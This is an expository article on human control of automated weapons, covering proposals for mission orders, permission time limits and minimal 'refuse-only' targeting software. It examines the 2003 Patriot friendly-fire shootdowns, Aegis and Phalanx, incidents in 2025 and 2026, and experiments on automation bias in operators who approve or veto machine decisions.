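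If the radio link fails just after the drone has sent its photographs, nobody can confirm the labels or authorise force, so the drone may not fire. It can keep following the ship until it runs low on fuel or reaches a preset time limit, and then it takes whichever step the planners chose for that event. If they chose no step for an exception, the default is "halt and await further orders". The drawback of treating no reply as a refusal is that the pirates could board the merchant ship while an armed drone waits nearby.

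A more worrying default is that if the planners leave out the failure branch for a goal, failure leads to the same next step as success. That makes sense for a search, since the drone may need to move on whether or not it finds anything, but much less sense for a request to a human. If the request to confirm the labels timed out and counted as a failure, a drone with no failure branch would go on to the warnings with labels that nobody had checked. It would still lack authority to fire, which is a separate condition, but it might be threatening a fishing crew. A simple addition to the ontology would prevent this by rejecting any mission in which a step that asks for permission lacks its own failure branch.

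### Permission stored in memory

The pirate mission requires a commander to order lethal force before the drone uses it. More generally, Brutzman and colleagues allow people to authorise force either live or in advance, by storing the permission in the robot's memory. If the commander stores the permission before launch, the drone can fire without hearing from the commander again, and the same series of steps describes an autonomous weapon.

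It can be unclear how long even a live permission lasts. The diagram requires that lethal force is "still authorized" during an attack, but it does not specify how a drone out of contact would determine this. In this invented example, the commander authorises an attack at 14:00 and the link fails at 14:04. At 14:06 the merchant ship reports that the pirates have taken hostages into their boats, and the commander tries to call off the attack.

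| How long the permission lasts | When the drone must stop |
|---|---|
| Until the commander withdraws it | When the link returns, or it runs out of ammunition or fuel |
| Ten minutes | 14:10 |
| Only while the link works | 14:04 |

With the ten-minute limit, the drone could still fire on the hostages for four minutes. With the strictest rule, it could not fire on them at all. But if there had been no hostages, that rule would have made it abandon the ship in the middle of a fight. No setting is best for every mission, so the planners should have to choose one, and the checking software should reject orders that leave the setting blank.

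By 2020, Brutzman and colleagues had listed "permission periods" among the constraints that orders can contain, but had left the precise coding of time limits and other stopping conditions to future work. They also mentioned "time-outs for delegation" as a way to represent rules of engagement. The phrase could mean that the delegated power ends at the time-out or that it starts then.

Their answer to forged or missing permissions is more developed. Every order would carry a digital signature, and ships and robots would keep a shared, numbered record of their messages on a blockchain. An enemy who captured a drone could not sign an order to attack, and a gap in the numbering would reveal a lost message. Jamming could still block a permission, but a drone that needs a live, signed order would then hold fire.

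### The hospital ship

In the team's hardest mission, set in a harbour, saboteurs board a hospital ship and attach transmitters that imitate the signals of an attacking warship. In one version, a swarm of defensive robots responds to any signal above a set strength and attacks the hospital ship. In the other, the robots move towards the signal, try to identify its source and ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the defenders search for the saboteurs.

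The second version adds an identification step and a human decision to the first, so we can't tell which of them saved the ship. The designers also wrote the human's refusal into the script, so we can learn little from the scenario about how often a person who believes the harbour is under attack would refuse. The scenario is still a good argument against firing on a single kind of evidence.

A human checkpoint that protects a hospital ship from its own side's robots might also delay the defence of a destroyer. Brutzman and colleagues use the example of the destroyer USS Cole, which al-Qaeda bombers in a small boat attacked in Yemen in October 2000. They write that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response.

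The team ran the rescue of a sailor overboard as an interactive simulation and displayed all four missions in its simulator, but called for full demonstrations of the method on every mission. It reported no trial with an armed vehicle. It proposed that robots should earn qualifications as sailors do, at four levels, from rescues close to the ship to the use of force against an enemy who uses deception. A robot that passed the fourth level would give commanders far better evidence than a consistent set of orders does.

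### Canning's rule

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a much simpler limit in 2006: machines should target machines, and people should target people. He complains in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that the usual practice "welds" an operator to every armed robot, which makes large numbers of them too expensive. Under his rule, a robot could find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, but would have to switch to remote control to attack a person. It would also warn the enemy first, and might use non-lethal force to drive people away from their weapons, so that soldiers who abandoned them could survive.

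The law of war doesn't require this restraint. An Air Force lawyer quoted in the slides says there is legally no difference between targeting an armed enemy and targeting the gun. Canning narrows the target list partly to reduce political objections, and points to weapons that already work this way. One is the CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, which used sound to distinguish submarines from surface ships and released a torpedo only when it detected a submarine.

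CAPTOR also shows the weak point, since a torpedo that destroys a submarine will probably kill its crew. People stand near weapons, hold them or sit inside them. Canning accepts that some of them may die as "a secondary consequence" and relies on the warning to reduce the number, but the warning helps more with some targets than with others.

| Target | Who is in danger | Would a warning help? |
|---|---|---|
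| Missile in flight | Nobody aboard | There is nobody to warn |
| Unattended rocket launcher | Passers-by | Yes, if they hear and understand it |
| Rifle | The person holding it | Yes, if there is time to drop it |
| Submarine at sea | The whole crew | Hardly, since they can't leave |

The rule works well for the missile and fairly well for the launcher. For the submarine, it changes how the attack is described but not how many people die. The slides also contain an exception that could apply so often that the rule would have little effect. A robot under fire may "kill the source", on the grounds that hostile intent is already clear, and in a ground war the source will often be a person with a rifle.

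The older weapons on Canning's list caused relatively little controversy, partly because of where navies and armies used them. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It warns that forces are loosening the limits on both places and targets. Canning's rule needs geographic limits as well, because on its own it would let a robot attack a rocket launcher in a school playground as readily as one in an empty desert, since both are machines.

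### Software that can only refuse

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz would give the machine no role in choosing targets. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they call for "minimally-just" AI, which would prevent attacks on protected symbols such as the red cross, on protected sites and on people who signal surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) contrasts this "MinAI" with a "MaxAI" that would also determine which attacks are acceptable or even obligatory, and could therefore make life-and-death decisions. Arkin's governor is closer to MaxAI, because it has to find an obligation to fire and weigh the likely harm. A MinAI needs only a list of things to avoid, so engineers could add it to weapons that armies already own. Galliott argues that fear of speculative AI has held back improvements of this kind.

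Software that can only withhold fire can still make matters worse if the crew relies on it too much. Suppose a crew spots 90% of protected sites unaided, and the software spots 80% of those the crew misses. The share that both miss falls from 10% to 2%. If the crew becomes careless and spots only 70%, both miss 6%, which is still an improvement. The crew's own rate would have to fall below 50% for the software to do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and they assume that the software does equally well on the sites the crew finds hard. The benefit is smaller if something such as smoke hides a red cross from both.

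An enemy can also abuse the signs. If soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, the software will block an attack on it. Misusing the emblem this way breaks the law of war, but that won't stop everyone. The best response is to have the software report why it blocked the attack, so that a person can look at other evidence, such as soldiers unloading shells. That person then needs the power to override the block, which brings back the difficulties of Arkin's two-key rule. Removing the check altogether would still be worse, because the bombing of a hospital can't be undone.

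In practice, protected people often carry no sign, which makes them harder to recognise. Most civilians wear ordinary clothes, and the ICRC says that autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers. Symbols are easier to recognise, and armies could make them easier still. *A next generation protective emblem* explains that the existing rules already allow lights, radio signals and radar beacons as well as a flag or patch, and explores options for an emblem that the sensors on autonomous weapons could recognise. A beacon works in darkness and smoke, but it also reveals a hospital's location to an enemy who wants to attack it.

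*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) uses Athena AI, a working tool similar to MinAI, as a case study. The tool, from a small Australian company, identifies people and objects that forces may not target and shows them to the operator, for example while a target vehicle drives through a town and the people around it keep changing. It supports the person who decides whether to attack, whereas a MinAI aboard the weapon could itself prevent an attack.

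### Signing for the future

In *Meaningful human command*, Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that a commander sign an advance control directive setting out the limits. It is modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to say which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The directive is meant for machines that act too fast for a person to follow, such as missile defences, and for those that do so little for so long that nobody could keep paying attention, such as a drone crossing the deep ocean.

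Before signing the directive, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation, with fast events slowed down and slow ones sped up. The directive would state the allowed missions, the commander's aims and risk tolerance, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged vehicle and what records to keep. A senior commander would need to understand a summary of each directive and would accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Devitt argues that, as with a patient's consent, a commander who received only part of the facts could not be morally responsible for the result.

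Devitt cites extensive evidence that medical care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, since a patient's condition can change quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. But Devitt argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that its designers can restrict it to a few functions. Good planning may then be possible for some of those functions, such as sending robots into a collapsed mine or a torpedo to disable a ship.

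That solves only half of the problem, because conditions can change even if the machine doesn't, and in war an enemy is trying to change them. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard wheels as a truck with 95% confidence. Under the proposal, the machine would compare the conditions it finds with those in the directive. This would help if the weather turned or a sensor failed, but not if a ceasefire began, because cameras can't detect one.

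The remaining protection is a time limit, which US policy also uses. Suppose events important enough to make a commander reconsider happen at random, once every 24 hours on average. The chance of at least one happening within *t* hours of signing is 1 − e^(−t/24).

| Permission lasts | Chance that conditions change first |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 6 hours | 22% |
| 24 hours | 63% |
| 72 hours | 95% |

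A torpedo that reaches its target within the hour will probably meet roughly the situation its commander approved. An underwater drone that waits three days for a passing warship will probably meet a different one, however carefully the commander rehearsed, unless it can surface to check whether its orders still stand.

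## Patriot in 2003: automatic engagement with a human veto

Arkin's governor and Brutzman's mission orders ran only in simulation. Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has been used in several wars, and its crews can switch between consent control and veto control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. Published summaries of the official inquiries show fairly well how each launch was permitted and why nobody withdrew that permission.

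### Two modes and an improvised third

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. The radar tracks an object, software classifies it by its flight path and other features, and a symbol appears on the operators' screens. The next step depends on the system's mode, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

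| | Semi-automatic | Automatic | Automatic, launchers on standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| To allow a launch | An operator authorises it | The crew does nothing | Someone orders a launcher to "ready" |
| To prevent a launch | The crew does nothing | An operator halts the engagement | The crew leaves the launchers on standby |
| After a launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight | The same | The same |

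The last column shows an arrangement that commanders improvised during the 2003 war, after the first shootdown.

In automatic mode, operators have only a few seconds to veto an engagement, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems and their operators. They have no more time to assess a fast missile in semi-automatic mode, but in that mode the system does not launch if they respond too late.

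Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States built in the early 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer largely fought the battle by itself. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The "engage hold" command in the Army's 2020 manual, which exempts one target from automatic fire, is the sort of control he has in mind.

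When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step of the engagement. The Army left the war very confident in the system, but some of that confidence was misplaced. Officially, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its overall success rate below 9%.

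### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

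The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The classification failed first, because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a jet descending towards its own runway met them. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have.

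Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not send the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered either query.

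The crew's check also added less evidence than it seemed to. The software already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the board concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the classification altogether. A useful second check has to draw on evidence the first did not use, but when the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were repeating part of what the software had already taken into account.

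Headquarters might have supplied such a check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic in the area. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had seen it. The crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anyone for permission.

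That left the crew's own judgement, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Bode and Watts cite an account in which the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit their radar, so waiting would have looked reckless to them.

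It isn't clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests consent control, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference here, because a crew who had learned to trust the symbol and fire early would probably have approved the launch even if it had required their consent.

The two countries stressed different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and flight routes planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries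 were. The British explanation is more convincing, because a silent transponder explains why the Tornado didn't appear friendly but not why it appeared to be a missile.

Britain's changes dealt mainly with its own aircraft. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The board also asked for closer coordination between the people who planned flights and those who ran operations.

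### The F/A-18

US commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This arrangement, which lasted until 2 April, turned veto control back into something like consent control.

That night, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more credible,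 and the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same real threat.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it. Standby was the only thing preventing a launch, and the order removed it. In the terms used for the permission-to-fire flag, the logic was:

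launch = automatic mode AND track classed as missile AND launcher ready AND NOT veto

The first two conditions were already true. The order made the third true, and nobody supplied a veto, so the battery launched two missiles.

Official accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to the Washington Post's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, in a copy reposted by another site, quotes the investigation as finding that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and broke procedure by doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version better.

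The improvised safeguard had a basic flaw, because the order to make the launchers ready also allowed them to fire. Separate "arm" and "fire" messages, as in the Pentagon's later safety guide, would have let the tactical director prepare the launchers without releasing any missiles. Semi-automatic mode would also have let him do this, but the commanders may have had a good reason not to switch the batteries to it, since they were expecting more ballistic missiles.

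Hawley traces the original error to electromagnetic interference between radars, which produced a false missile track. The query that failed to identify the Tornado could not have exposed this error, because neither a real missile nor a false track would reply. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Central Command's summary says instead that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, but does not explain how.

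Either way, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery independently had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a false missile track, both would do so only once in a million cases. But they used the same kind of radar and the same software in the same place, so whatever caused a false track in one could easily cause one in the other. If the second battery repeated half of the first one's false tracks, both would be wrong once in 2,000 cases.

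Someone could still have aborted the missiles after launch. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight. In the reposted NBC News story, White's father says the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after launch. In that time, the tactical director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, doubt a threat that two batteries had reported, and send the abort command. Central Command told The Washington Post that the case warranted no disciplinary action.

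After this second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get that approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By then Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve every Patriot shot.

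### The crews

In 1992, Hawley warned the Army that it would have problems if it kept using automatic mode as it had against the Scuds. He was not surprised when Major General Michael Vane asked in 2004 how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley largely concluded that a human veto can't be a reliable safeguard. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and after weeks without an incident they stop making the checks that would catch a mistake. Laboratory studies of automation bias describe the same tendency. When something unusual does happen, operators first have to work out what the system has been doing. The Army made the problem worse between the two Iraq wars by reducing Patriot crews' training and experience, because it assumed that a more automatic system could be run by less skilled operators.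 Hawley thinks such a system needs more skilled operators, because the cases left to them are the hard ones.

Training also relied too much on what the Army's board called "rote drills". Crews practised responding correctly to a threat on the screen, and seldom had to decide whether the threat was real. The British board also found that the crew that fired on the Tornado was fully trained, but not in recognising false alarms. A reporter embedded with Patriot units, whom Bode and Watts quote, saw operators trying to tell whether the missiles on their screens existed.

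Hawley's account calls for some caution because it is partly about his having been right, but the two boards support most of it, as does the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited heavy missile attacks better than the war that took place. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

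The Army did some of this. It added oversight to its engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. During tests of new software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The displays were also slow to change. In 2018, Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* described the manufacturer's work on their "first new look in decades".

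*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases, including the Patriot shootdowns, looks for an earlier cause in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley makes a similar point. The Pentagon usually settles a system's requirements first and tests it with users near the end, when redesigning it would cost too much. A real crew testing a prototype might find a problem like the missing step between "ready" and "fire" in an afternoon.

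US forces have long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase. Hawley says that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". With a poorly trained crew, he argues, an automated weapon is in effect fully automatic. Bode and Watts conclude that human control over air defence systems has become meaningless in specific targeting decisions. This seems too sweeping. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, and a better-trained crew with a working data link might well have saved the aircraft. The conclusion fits the F/A-18 case better, because the people in charge did not know that their next order would fire the weapon.

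### The case for automatic fire

The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Most of the system's engagements were therefore correct, and slower ones might have let a missile through.

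The argument is stronger for a salvo. If 20 missiles arrive and the battery has to engage all of them within a minute, an operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only six in time. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack, and warns that operators who trust it too little could also cause deaths.

Iraq, however, fired only nine missiles at the defended areas in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries shot down two of those aircraft. That was a low rate per flight, about one in 20,000, but because Iraq fired so few missiles, the two aircraft made up 18% of all 11 engagements.

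| War | Missiles engaged | Friendly flights | Friendly aircraft hit at the 2003 rate | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| Hypothetical heavy attack | 500 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

To bring the share of wrong engagements in 2003 down to 1%, Patriot would have had to hit no more than about one friendly aircraft in every 450,000 flights. No classifier is likely to be that good when transponders fail as often as they did. (A real calculation would also need to know how many flights passed within view of a battery, and how often.)

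The sensible response is for crews to work in semi-automatic mode by default, switch to automatic when early-warning sensors report a salvo, and switch back when it ends. A person would still give consent, but only once for the whole raid, and it would last only a few minutes. Crews would have to switch quickly and would sometimes be too late. That risk seems worth taking when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but much less so when dozens of missiles are incoming.

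### Aegis and Phalanx

Warship crews face the same choice with less time. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, lets a crew write instructions, called doctrine statements, in advance. These specify how the system should respond to a track of a certain speed, height and direction, including whether it may fire without the crew's approval. The crew can prevent all launches with a fire-inhibit switch. Aegis therefore has more of the intermediate settings that Hawley found missing from Patriot.

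Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at close range, leaves people less to do. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament that in automatic mode it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The crew's main decision is when to switch that mode on. They can also order it to hold fire, but must do so before a friendly aircraft comes close. Bode and Watts report that several similar systems, including the Goalkeeper gun, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves almost no time for a veto.

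Having a human decide doesn't solve the problem by itself. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending, apparently because the system had given it a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft. He decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. A longer veto window would not necessarily have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed someone to recheck the airliner's altitude.

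### Air and drone defence in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that US forces use. American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack without casualties among either country's personnel, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking his audience to imagine being the tactical director there, a lieutenant aged 25 or 26 who had waited years for that day. So a crew can get through General Vane's minute of panic and still defend its base. The crews at Al Udeid also had an advantage over those of 2003, because an early-warning operator sat beside the tactical director to announce an imminent attack.

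In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed a second. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the error to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship had spent hours among drones and anti-ship missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a legal officer in the strike group noticing friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a missile, soon followed by a call of "Stop shooting at us". So, as in 2003, someone outside the crew that fired had the right information, but it didn't reach that crew in time.

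In March 2026, during the war with Iran, U.S. Central Command announced that three American F-15s had been in a friendly fire incident in Kuwait and that their pilots were safe. A week later, an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 civilians and damaged homes. The American and Bahraini governments blamed an Iranian drone, but academic researchers concluded in a Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, that an interceptor from an American-operated Patriot battery was probably involved. Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved. Whatever went wrong there, a battery can classify its target correctly and still harm people beneath the interceptor's path, so crews defending a city need limits on both what they may intercept and where.

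Cheap drones have added to the pressure for speed. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment for US bases and critical infrastructure, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. The order covers safety reviews, software approvals and radio frequencies, and requires reviewers to treat delays as operational risks. The measures concern how quickly equipment reaches troops and do not specify who may authorise it to fire.

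Above an American base, friendly and civilian aircraft will outnumber hostile drones by an even wider margin than in Iraq. Some false alarms are tolerable for equipment that only jams a drone's radio, but not for a gun or missile in automatic mode. Under the directive, a single task force will collect hazard assessments from across the services, which could help. In 2003, however, the Pentagon already knew from its exercises that the identification system was unreliable, and crews still used it in the war.

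## Experiments on people who approve or veto machine choices

The two Patriot shootdowns show that a human override can fail, but not how often it fails or whether another arrangement would have worked better. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving people a machine that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they correct it.

People can err in either direction. Automation bias includes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. If *e* is the share of a machine's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the operator catches and *f* the share of right ones that the operator rejects by mistake, then:

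wrong attacks prevented = e × d

right attacks lost = (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of a machine's recommendations to attack are wrong, and the operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 recommendations, the operator stops 30 wrong attacks and 95 correct ones. An experiment that measures only how often operators reject wrong recommendations, or only how often they reject correct ones, can't show how useful the override is.

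### Supervising several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual, consent and veto control. Twelve people used all three to supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. The software was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half, and nobody told them which version they had. People performed clearly better under consent control than under manual or veto control. However, only six people saw any wrong suggestions, and they saw few, so the experiment can't give a precise estimate of how much better consent control is.

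Cummings and Mitchell gave each operator four simulated drones and a set of targets to destroy in a limited time, with four levels of help from the software. When the workload was low, the operators' strategies changed little as the help increased. Operators under veto control showed signs of automation bias.

If operators check less carefully when they can veto an attack than when they must consent to it, the difference in the share of wrong attacks that go ahead is larger than the share of requests left unanswered. For example, suppose an operator answers 60% of requests in time and, among those, spots 80% of wrong targets when asked for consent but only 60% when given a veto. Then 12% of wrong attacks go ahead under consent control and 64% under veto control. Of the 52-point difference, 40 points come from unanswered requests and 12 from poorer checking.

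Consent takes more of the operator's time, though. If each drone needs approval every two minutes and each request takes 20 seconds to consider, four drones occupy the operator for two-thirds of the time and six leave no time for anything else. If a commander adds a seventh drone without adding an operator, answers will be late or rushed. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put information overload first in a list of ten problems for people supervising networked forces.

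### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would abandon their own judgement when a robot disagreed with it. Participants watched eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. To make people take the task seriously, the experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

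The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random, and they never found out whether they had been right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

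The last two rows cover only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Its appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, people changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. An army therefore can't expect a plain text display to stop operators from deferring to its software.

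Random advice does more damage than it might seem. A person who is right 72% of the time is also right in about 72% of the cases where a random adviser disagrees, so giving way is usually a mistake. But the participants didn't know the advice was random. For a choice between two answers, if a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then:

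chance that the adviser is right when they disagree = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When a person and an adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right only if its accuracy, *q*, is greater than the person's, *p*. If the person is right 65% of the time, an adviser that answers at random is right in 35% of disagreements, while one that is right 80% of the time is right in 68% of them. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Given that belief, changing their answers was reasonable. They were wrong to think the robot was competent, but nothing in the task could correct that belief.

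Holbrook and colleagues' word "overtrust" therefore fairly describes the outcome. The experiment shows what can happen when operators never learn the results of their decisions, but not that people would keep trusting a machine after watching it fail. Operators in war often don't learn the results either, and a crew that strikes a building from the air may not find out for months who was inside.

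Participants were also less likely to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies, so they were harder to talk into an attack than out of one. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An operator may therefore sound sure only because the machine agreed.

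Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not model military targeting. The participants were students and members of the public, and the task tested their memory of a symbol, whereas a real analyst can review the video or ask for another source.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people evidence they could check themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

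People switched in 23% of the rounds where they had the chance. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted rate of switching to follow an AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

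Switching doesn't by itself show bias, however, because half of the advice was right. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, even without a time limit. It is sensible for someone who can't do the task to take advice from a system that might be able to.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will soon command soldiers, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those with right advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the analysis included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

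The cadets switched less than half as often as the matched public, which is encouraging evidence from a military sample. They also distinguished more between advisers, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The matched public responded almost equally to both.

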